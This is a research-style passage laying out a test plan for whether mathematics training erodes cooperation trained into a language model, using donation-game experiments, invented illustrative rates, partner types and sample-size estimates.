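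### A test plan

The missing experiment would compare two versions of one model. A developer would train one version to cooperate, for example with Advantage Alignment, and leave the other unchanged. Both would then receive the same mathematics training, with the same number of updates. The unchanged version is the control, which would show how mathematics training affects cooperation in a model that was not trained to cooperate.

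Suppose the tests gave these invented cooperation rates:

| | Before mathematics | After mathematics | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to cooperate | 95% | 80% | 1.56 |
| Control | 40% | 30% | 0.44 |

The trained model lost more than three times as much in log-odds, although the two falls look fairly similar in percentage points, at 15 and 10. About 0.44 of the trained model's loss in log-odds would be a general effect of mathematics training, and the other 1.1 specific to the cooperation it had learned.

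A third run should train the cooperative model on single rounds of the donation game, rewarding it only for its own payoff. In theory, this should destroy cooperation. If the tests don't detect a decline after this run, they aren't sensitive enough, and a finding of "no change" after mathematics training would be weak evidence that cooperation survived.

#### Four kinds of partner

The test game could be a repeated donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, in which each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another. Games then last ten rounds on average. The table shows the total payoff that three simple strategies would earn against different partners, if nobody makes mistakes:

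| Partner | Always cooperate | Tit-for-Tat | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| A stranger that plays Tit-for-Tat | 20 | 20 | 3 |
| A fixed defector | −10 | −1 | 0 |
| A selfish agent trained against it | −10 | 20 | 0 |

The last row assumes that the selfish agent finds its best response. Tit-for-Tat and unconditional cooperation look the same in tests against copies or friendly strangers, so a developer who ran only those tests could fail to notice that a training stage had removed the model's tendency to retaliate.

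When a model plays against a copy of itself after mathematics training, both players have changed. If they cooperate less, each may be reacting to the other. The developer should therefore also pair the new model with a frozen copy from before that training, and show both versions the same written histories, as *CoopShift* does.

Strangers should include models from other developers and cooperative agents from separate training runs, which may have learned different norms. Concordia's resident and visitor arrangements would show whether the model can keep its own norm when it is in the majority and adapt to another when it is a newcomer.

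The model should lose little to a partner that always defects. It should then play with a new, cooperative partner while the earlier game is still in its context. If it defects against the new partner, the defector's influence has carried over to the new game.

Each checkpoint needs a new selfish agent, trained against the frozen model with the same budget, because an agent trained against an earlier version may miss weaknesses that later training created. The agent's payoff matters as well as its cooperation rate. If it earns well over 20 while the model earns well under 20, it has probably learned to extort the model.

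#### Prompts, timing and sample size

The developer should run every test with the actions named "Cooperate" and "Defect" and again with neutral names, each time with and without reasoning. Some games should also announce their last round. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* distinguishes models that cooperate for its own sake from those that cooperate strategically, partly by how they play at the end of a game. A model that cooperates only for strategic reasons should stop cooperating in an announced last round and is also more likely to stop when payoffs change.

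Tests at several points during the mathematics stage would show whether cooperation is still falling when training ends. Detecting a fall from 95% to 90% takes about 430 independent decisions at each checkpoint, with the usual 80% power and 5% significance level. Rounds within the same game are not independent, so the simplest approach is to count one decision per game, such as the first move. The developer also needs to repeat the whole training sequence with several random seeds, because two runs of the same mathematics training may move cooperation in different directions by chance, and testing each model on more games can't correct for that.
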